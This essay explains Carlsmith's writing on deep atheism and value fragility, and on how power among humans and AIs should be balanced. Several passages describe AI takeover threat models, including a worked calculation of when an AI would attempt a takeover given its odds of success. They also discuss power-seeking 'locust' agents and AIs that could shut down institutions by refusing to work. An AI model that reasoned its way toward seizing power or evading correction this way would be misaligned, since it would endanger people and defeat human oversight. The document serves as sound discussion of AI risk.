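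The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But taken to extremes, Alexander suggests, utilitarianism calls for filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality calls for spending all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

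Even people who think alike can end up wanting very different things. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to get rid of suffering. They read the same blogs and argue in the same style, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. The classical utilitarians might then split over exactly which kind of pleasure is best. Yudkowsky has written that if you start to alter an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI makes from it falls rapidly. If he is right, each faction would create a universe of little value to the others, as a paperclipper would.

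Selfishness leads to the same result more simply, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Perhaps people's selfish wants would be satisfied early on, leaving their more generous values to decide what happens to the rest of the universe. But if that would make people safe, Carlsmith asks, why couldn't someone build an AI whose wants are also satisfied early?

Carlsmith also thinks that the usual explanation of how an AI's values go wrong fits people uncomfortably well. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a mess of interconnected parts with no clearly separate goal, so what they end up wanting will depend on how they resolve their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that an agent's false beliefs get corrected when its predictions fail, but nothing comparable corrects its utility function, and many different sets of values are stable on reflection. Human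 minds are messy too, and how people resolve their inner conflicts also depends on small details. Two humans start out much more alike than a human and an AI do, with similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, but Carlsmith objects that nobody has shown they are alike enough to end up with similar values.

The argument rests on five claims. Intelligent agents tend to seek power. After AGI, something will optimize the future very hard. Under that much optimization, goals that used to lead to similar outcomes lead to very different ones (extremal Goodhart). Small differences in values can therefore destroy nearly all of the future's value (fragility). And if there are no moral truths to discover, reflection has no fixed endpoint that would bring different agents back into agreement. Someone who accepts all five claims, and has no evidence that people's values converge, has reason to see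 other people as paperclippers.

Carlsmith follows this reasoning to its end, mostly as a joke. If only his exact values can save the future, he had better become dictator. But his values would change slightly if he read a book, fell in love or got indigestion, so the dictator has to be him at this very moment, which has passed by the time he finishes the thought. The "even deeper atheism" of the title extends distrust to other human beings, whom Yudkowsky still trusts. The deeper atheist trusts only himself, and in the limit only his present self.

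Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith holds this view. Carlsmith says only that the five commitments have "a certain momentum" towards it. He thinks all five are open to question, and that it may not be hard to avoid the conclusion by changing one of them or by finding evidence that people's values converge. He also believes that a great many humans, given absolute power, would bring about something far better than a universe of paperclips, both because they wouldn't kill everyone and because of the world they would make. He is also wary of comparing agents by their ideal universes.

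### How much agreement Yudkowsky assumed

The easiest reply is that people would agree if they reflected well enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis" and says that atheists who pride themselves on facing facts should be suspicious of it. Yudkowsky had offered some defence of it years earlier, though he relied on such agreement less than one might expect.

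Part of his defence comes from evolution. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, a post from 2008, argues that complex adaptations have to be nearly universal in a species. If gene B is useful only in combination with gene A, natural selection won't favour B much until almost everyone has A. The complex machinery of the human mind must therefore be much the same in everybody. This is good evidence that people share the capacities for love, anger and boredom. But the same machinery can produce different values in people who grow up in different cultures, and it can also direct people towards different things, as it does with Bob and Sally. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook changes in human values because they think culture matters little compared with DNA.

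In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky treats agreement among humans as the default assumption. In his example, Bob and Sally disagree about abortion, but each expects that most people, including the other, would come round to their view after learning the facts and hearing the arguments. They can therefore have a real disagreement in which one of them is mistaken. Yudkowsky contrasts them with a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser, which don't disagree about anything and simply do different things. He thinks it is extreme to say this of another human. Even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other people if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about them.

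But Yudkowsky allows for exceptions. He admits that some psychopaths might refuse the pill, and Bob, in his example, accepts that he and Sally might turn out to differ in principle, in which case they were wrong to think they were disagreeing. The philosopher Richard Chappell considers this a serious problem, since the two would surely still disagree about abortion even if neither could ever persuade the other.

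Bob is also happy to talk of one shared morality if his and Sally's meanings match "up to the third decimal place", which fits badly with the claim that value is fragile. A match that close is plenty for an argument about abortion, but whether it is enough for one of them to rearrange the galaxies on behalf of both depends on the tails, as in the calculation above.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already asked what a superintelligence should do for humanity. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The AI would work out everyone's volition in a similar way, by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together".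 It would then act where those wishes cohere.

He expected several things to bring people together. Some disagreements are about facts, and others come from poor reasoning or from impulses people wish they didn't have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

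The proposal doesn't require complete agreement, however. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI should give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave most of the future to people themselves. If human wishes were too chaotic, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely". He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent. In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI likewise acts only to the extent that most people would want the same things after this idealisation. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips and still disagree about much else.

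Yudkowsky also did not assume that the agreement would be pleasant. He worried that only 20% of people might care about niceness after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone do what they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings to torture them, since the rule would not harm those voters. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to build in protections against it, because he thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and say yes or no.

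Yudkowsky hoped that people's values would converge and thought it fairly likely, but he designed his proposal knowing they might not. He therefore didn't simply assume that everyone wants the same thing. This doesn't answer Carlsmith, though, because humans who agree only about avoiding disaster could still find one another's ideal futures worthless. Carlsmith's earlier problem with idealisation also applies, because "if we knew more and thought faster" describes many possible processes and somebody has to choose one.

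### Whether people need to want the same things

Readers of the second essay suggested ways for people to trust one another without their values converging. One is that people's values refer to each other's. If Alice wants Bob to have whatever he wants, her ideal future will have room for his, however strange it is, even if she doesn't share his tastes.

How much she leaves for Bob depends on how her values add up. Suppose she gives 60% of the weight to her own project and 40% to Bob's. If the value of each project grows in proportion to its resources, she does best to give Bob nothing, since every star is worth more to her in her own project. If the value grows only with the square root of the resources, she does best to give him about 31%. Caring about others therefore protects them best when it is strong or when the returns on one's own plans diminish. This care also has to survive reflection,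 and Carlsmith's doubts about reflection apply to it as much as to any other value.

Another reader thought people's instincts might matter more than their theories. On this view, moral theories are mostly attempts to justify what people already feel, and someone who gained enormous power would change their theory before acting on its stranger conclusions. This weakens Alexander's comparison, since hardly any utilitarian would fill the universe with drugged rats. But it doesn't help with selfishness, because selfish people share an instinct that leads them to want different things.

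It may also be enough for a person's values to be included in the future without controlling it. Suppose everyone wants plenty of good food and nobody cares whether others starve. By Carlsmith's definition they are paperclippers to one another, yet they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everybody. This is perhaps the most useful of the replies, because many human wants are similarly limited and the universe has plenty of resources. It fails for anyone who wants all the matter in the universe, such as a utilitarian who regards every star not turned into happiness as a waste. Someone must also enforce the agreement.

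The last reply is that deeper atheists may not be able to trust even themselves. Power corrupts people, and one reader doubted that anyone, including his present self, could safely be given unlimited power. He didn't know how to reflect well without equals who could argue with him. If that is true of most people, becoming a dictator would be a poor way to protect even one's own values, because it would remove the people who keep one's thinking sane.

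Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2004. He didn't want the AI to work out what each person would become "alone in a padded cell", and he didn't trust his own present self either. To explain why, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists building a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He asked what advice he would give them, and what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew doing the same. Neither side could tell the other to adopt its values. The best advice both could give was to rely on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and to include everyone in the world.

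## What Carlsmith concludes about AI risk, 2024 to 2026

Carlsmith turns to his own view in the last part of the second essay and develops it in the rest of the series and in later work.

### From values to the balance of power

The deeper atheist judges every agent by imagining that it becomes superintelligent, turns its motives into a consistent utility function and rearranges the galaxies to maximise that function. The agent passes if you would be happy with the result. Carlsmith thinks we should be wary of this test, for people and for AIs, because its standard is so extreme that a good neighbour could easily fail it.

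Carlsmith argues that much of the danger comes from giving any agent absolute power and having it optimize as hard as it can. People never had a shared utility function. They get along partly because of shared norms, but also because checks and balances, incentives and limits on power mean that nobody has to find out what the others would do as dictator. He therefore treats part of the alignment problem as a problem about the balance of power. An AI with somewhat different values might be tolerable as one agent among many even if it would be a catastrophe as ruler of the universe.

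In his interview with Patel, Carlsmith explained that an AI's decision about whether to attempt a takeover becomes more complicated when power is spread out. It has to weigh what it would gain, how likely it is to succeed and how good its alternative is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total control is worth 100 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth 0 and peaceful coexistence is worth 20. An attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 20%. Strong institutions lower that chance, while a better deal for the AI raises the threshold, to 60% if coexistence were worth 60. But an AI that wants all the matter in the universe for paperclips would value almost any deal near 0, so deterring it would depend almost entirely on the institutions.

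Carlsmith doesn't find this very comforting, because AI may destroy the balance of power. Having many AIs wouldn't be enough either. He imagines staple-maximisers and thumbtack-maximisers fighting and trading, and asks whether all the humans are still dead. If value is fragile, a greater variety of AIs also makes it only slightly more likely that one of them has good values, just as throwing more badly aimed darts does little to help you hit a tiny target.

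Yudkowsky expects AIs to make deals among themselves and leave humans out, because humans will have nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this worry, and writes that if agents who are entirely indifferent to you hold roughly all the power, it is unsurprising if they treat you poorly. He thinks good values need some power behind them, but only enough to protect them, not total control.

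### Whether more agents make things worse

One commenter agreed with that claim about indifferent agents but suspected that people who fear AI rely on a stronger one, that every powerful agent with different values makes you worse off. If human values differ as much as the deeper atheist thinks, the stronger claim implies that ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive, because each newcomer reduces their share of power. Yet the commenter doubted that life would be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. A larger population invents and trades more, so people can live better even with a smaller share of the world.

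The commenter then applied this to AI, and doubted that 8 billion humans would be better off alone than alongside 72 billion human-level AIs. The commenter also doubted that 8 billion AIs, each nine times as powerful as a human, would make things worse. The commenter made an exception for AIs that were warlike, cut off from human culture or likely to unite against humans.

Another reader replied that ordinary people care about one another for their own sake and mostly behave decently even when nobody is watching. The reader said that perhaps 1% of people lie and cheat whenever it benefits them, and that they already do a lot of damage. In this reader's view, it would be a disaster if the population grew tenfold and all the newcomers were like that. The commenter answered with Adam Smith's point that the baker sells us bread out of self-interest, and added that selfish people also have good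 reasons to obey the law and protect their reputations.

The commenter is right that a difference in values doesn't by itself make newcomers a threat. But the baker needs customers and fears the police. In both of the commenter's examples, AIs hold about 90% of the power and might eventually not need human customers or fear human courts. Ordinary population growth has never created that situation. The reply about sociopaths adds that human societies run partly on goodwill, so their success is weak evidence about a population without any. The reply doesn't show that AIs would lack goodwill, since that depends on how people build them.

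### When control goes wrong

Three days before "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith published *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), which considers what happens when distrust turns into a wish to control everything. His main example is Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which names competition that nobody controls after a child-eating god. Alexander argues that anyone who sacrifices something good for more power is more likely to win, so competition gradually destroys whatever people value. He proposes putting a "Gardener" in charge of the universe to optimize it for human values, though he knows that central control risks another Stalin.

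Yudkowsky has argued that somebody must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and is only illustrating roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

Carlsmith also points out that if nearly every intelligent agent would like to rule the universe, as Yudkowsky's picture implies, then the only thing wrong with the paperclip AI is what it wants power for. But most people who hear that Bob is trying to become dictator are alarmed before they learn his plans, and history gives them good reason to be.

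Carlsmith thinks one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk is the claim that intelligent agents will converge on dangerous power-seeking, and he finds hope in the chance that it's false. An agent whose wants are easily satisfied, or that cares only about the near future, has much less to gain from ruling. Being willing to accept power that came with no practical or ethical downsides is also very different from trying to seize it. He still thinks the risk is disturbingly substantial, and he doesn't oppose all control. He thinks it should be illegal to build bioweapons in your basement, and that if the same logic applies to AI, we should follow it.

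A Gardener would be either a human or an AI. The researcher Tom Davidson compared the two in January 2025, in an article that Forethought republished as *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does, because developers reward them for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. But an agent that seizes power is probably worse than average, and people know much less about future AIs' values than about human values.

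A made-up example shows why that uncertainty matters. Suppose human and AI values are both normally distributed, with humans having an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AIs an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only agents scoring below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6. The AIs that seize power therefore have worse values on average than the humans who do, even though AIs as a whole have better values on average.

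Davidson thinks a picture like this is too hard on AIs, and he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. In his view, whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law and cooperation than on how good its long-term goals are. So an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they had given it bad goals. A human who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and humans are also more prone than AIs to sadism and revenge.

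This conclusion depends on Davidson's expectation that AIs will care about things humans recognise as good. Caring about those things wouldn't be enough if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks. Davidson also admits that developers may increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward getting things done, with less attention to kindness. His point about who seizes power is more secure. It makes Carlsmith's belief that a great many humans would create a far better universe than a paperclipper would less reassuring, because those humans may not be the ones who end up in charge.

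### Living with agents who want other things

In his Stanford lecture of 1 October 2024, Carlsmith described a neighbour who spends his time in his backyard on a hobby of very little value. Someone else could put the yard to better use, but we leave the neighbour alone because the yard is his. We wouldn't if he were torturing people there. Carlsmith wants people thinking about AI to draw on the long human tradition of handling different values by dividing things up, agreeing on rules and respecting boundaries. He also wants them to draw on ordinary niceness, which includes caring about what others want.

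Carlsmith therefore also objects that the paperclipper kills people, steals and overthrows governments, which is wrong whatever it does with the universe afterwards. A utilitarian who took people apart to build a happier universe would act wrongly for the same reason.

Carlsmith also thinks liberal norms are useful because they help agents with different values cooperate and avoid fighting, and he thinks this may remain true with AIs. A reader of the series doubted that it would, since our confidence in these norms comes from experience with humans, and AGI could change the economy enough to make that experience a poor guide. This is a serious problem for the practical argument, because a side that can take everything at no risk gains little from keeping a bargain. The norms would then survive only if the stronger side valued them for their own sake.

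Carlsmith also sees ethical limits on what people may do to AIs. Aligning an AI means shaping another agent's values, and he points out that we accept rational debate as a way to change people's values but condemn brainwashing. He thinks AIs may at some point be moral patients, beings whose interests matter in their own right, and that companies already treat them in ways that would be unacceptable if done to humans. He still thinks it can be right to influence the values of future agents if people take these ethical questions seriously.

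### How much of deep atheism he accepts

Carlsmith gave the Stanford students a tighter definition of deep atheism than the one in the essay. He defined it as naturalism, the denial that there is a perfect being or a goodness underlying reality, combined with moral anti-realism. He cares most here about one part of anti-realism, the claim that intelligent agents don't converge on the same values as they get smarter. He suggested perhaps adding a distrust of competition, because power wins competitions and power isn't the same as goodness.

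Carlsmith warned the students against deciding that deep atheism is false just because someone could use it to justify frightening behaviour. But he also stressed that worry about AI doesn't depend on any of this philosophy.

In the final essay of the series, "Loving a world you don't trust", Carlsmith agrees that a scout can't assume in advance that reality is good, and that death and suffering are enough to break some kinds of trust in the universe. He is "quite sympathetic" to the view that neither nature nor bare intelligence will reliably produce good results. But he would decide case by case how far to trust particular things, because evidence soon matters much more than priors. Anti-realism is by far his best guess about ethics, though he is less sure of it than some deep atheists he knows, and he wants humanity to be able to notice if moral realism turns out to be true.

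Carlsmith differs from other deep atheists more in his attitude to the world than in his beliefs about it. You can love your five-year-old son without trusting him with your finances. Likewise, two people can agree that the universe is indifferent and respond to it very differently. The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft looked at it with dread and the astronomer Carl Sagan with wonder, and Carlsmith sides with Sagan. He also borrows from G. K. Chesterton, who was loyal to the world as a patriot is to his country, and thought the world's misery was a reason to stay and fight for it. Carlsmith's loyalty has limits, though, and he thinks that if there were a hell, we should destroy it.

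Carlsmith calls the form of deep atheism he likes "humanism". He pictures people keeping a campfire alight in an uncaring darkness and taking responsibility for what happens around it. Smallpox, for example, was natural and simply bad, and people got rid of it. He worries that his many pages praising yin might suggest he has forgotten this, so he also praises yang for its seriousness and willingness to fight real enemies. He adds that humans are part of nature, so when they choose well they make reality a little better.

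One reader asked whether Carlsmith was describing his own temperament or recommending it to everyone. The essay mostly describes it, and would probably not persuade someone who sees the same facts and feels dread. But the distinction between trust and love is useful in practice, because someone can insist on strict safeguards for an AI and still treat it as a fellow creature, just as Treadwell could have carried bear spray and still admired the bears.

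### Whether good values can compete

Carlsmith returned to his distrust of competition in a July 2025 talk. He says in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that human labour will eventually be wildly uncompetitive with AI. That needn't mean human values lose, because AIs could work on people's behalf, much as a security guard protects someone else's children. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human work and thought, people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government. Voting and consumer choice would weaken without any sudden takeover. Carlsmith also thinks that good goals may themselves be a competitive handicap, even if AIs faithfully pursue the goals people give them.

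Some competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race that both sides would rather avoid. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help agents coordinate to prevent this. Coordination is less useful against what he calls a locust, an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources. Suppose burning an entire galaxy would get a spaceship to the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian and a paperclipper would both refuse because each has a use for the galaxy, and they could agree to travel more slowly. A locust would burn it and has no reason to make a deal. Agents with good values may have other disadvantages, such as refusing to lie or having to protect frail humans.

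The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to stop locusts from growing powerful. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of this control, at least against locust-like values. He had warned about Alexander's Gardener eighteen months earlier, but now accepts that somebody may have to do part of the Gardener's job. He still finds such control frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. It could lead to tyranny or permanent stagnation.

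How much locusts matter depends on facts nobody has yet established. They would need intelligence to build spaceships, so if consciousness comes with intelligence, their world might still have some value. They would also be less dangerous if defending a galaxy is easier than attacking one. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but wanted serious precautions if defence didn't have a clear advantage.

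### The values given to Claude

At Anthropic, Carlsmith has helped decide what values to give an actual AI, Claude. Claude's constitution gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct the model, including decisions to shut it down. Claude may refuse orders it considers wrong, and it should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. These rules fit the argument about the balance of power, because an AI's values don't have to be exactly right if people can still correct it, and an AI that refuses to help with a coup is less useful to a would-be dictator.

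By March 2026 Carlsmith, speaking for himself and not the company, was also pointing out weaknesses in this approach. He said that if AIs did all the work, they could shut down institutions just by refusing to continue. He didn't want every AI to have the same values, even good ones, because they might then all fail in the same way. He thought the evidence behind such documents was far too thin for decisions this important.

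Another problem, which Lawfare raises, is that AI constitutions don't come from a democratic process and no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. The company that writes the rules also interprets them, trains the model on them and can change them. Carlsmith wants companies to publish these documents and every change to them, and elected governments to oversee them. But he doesn't want a government to have sole control of the technology, because a state that no longer needed its people as workers or soldiers could easily become a tyranny.
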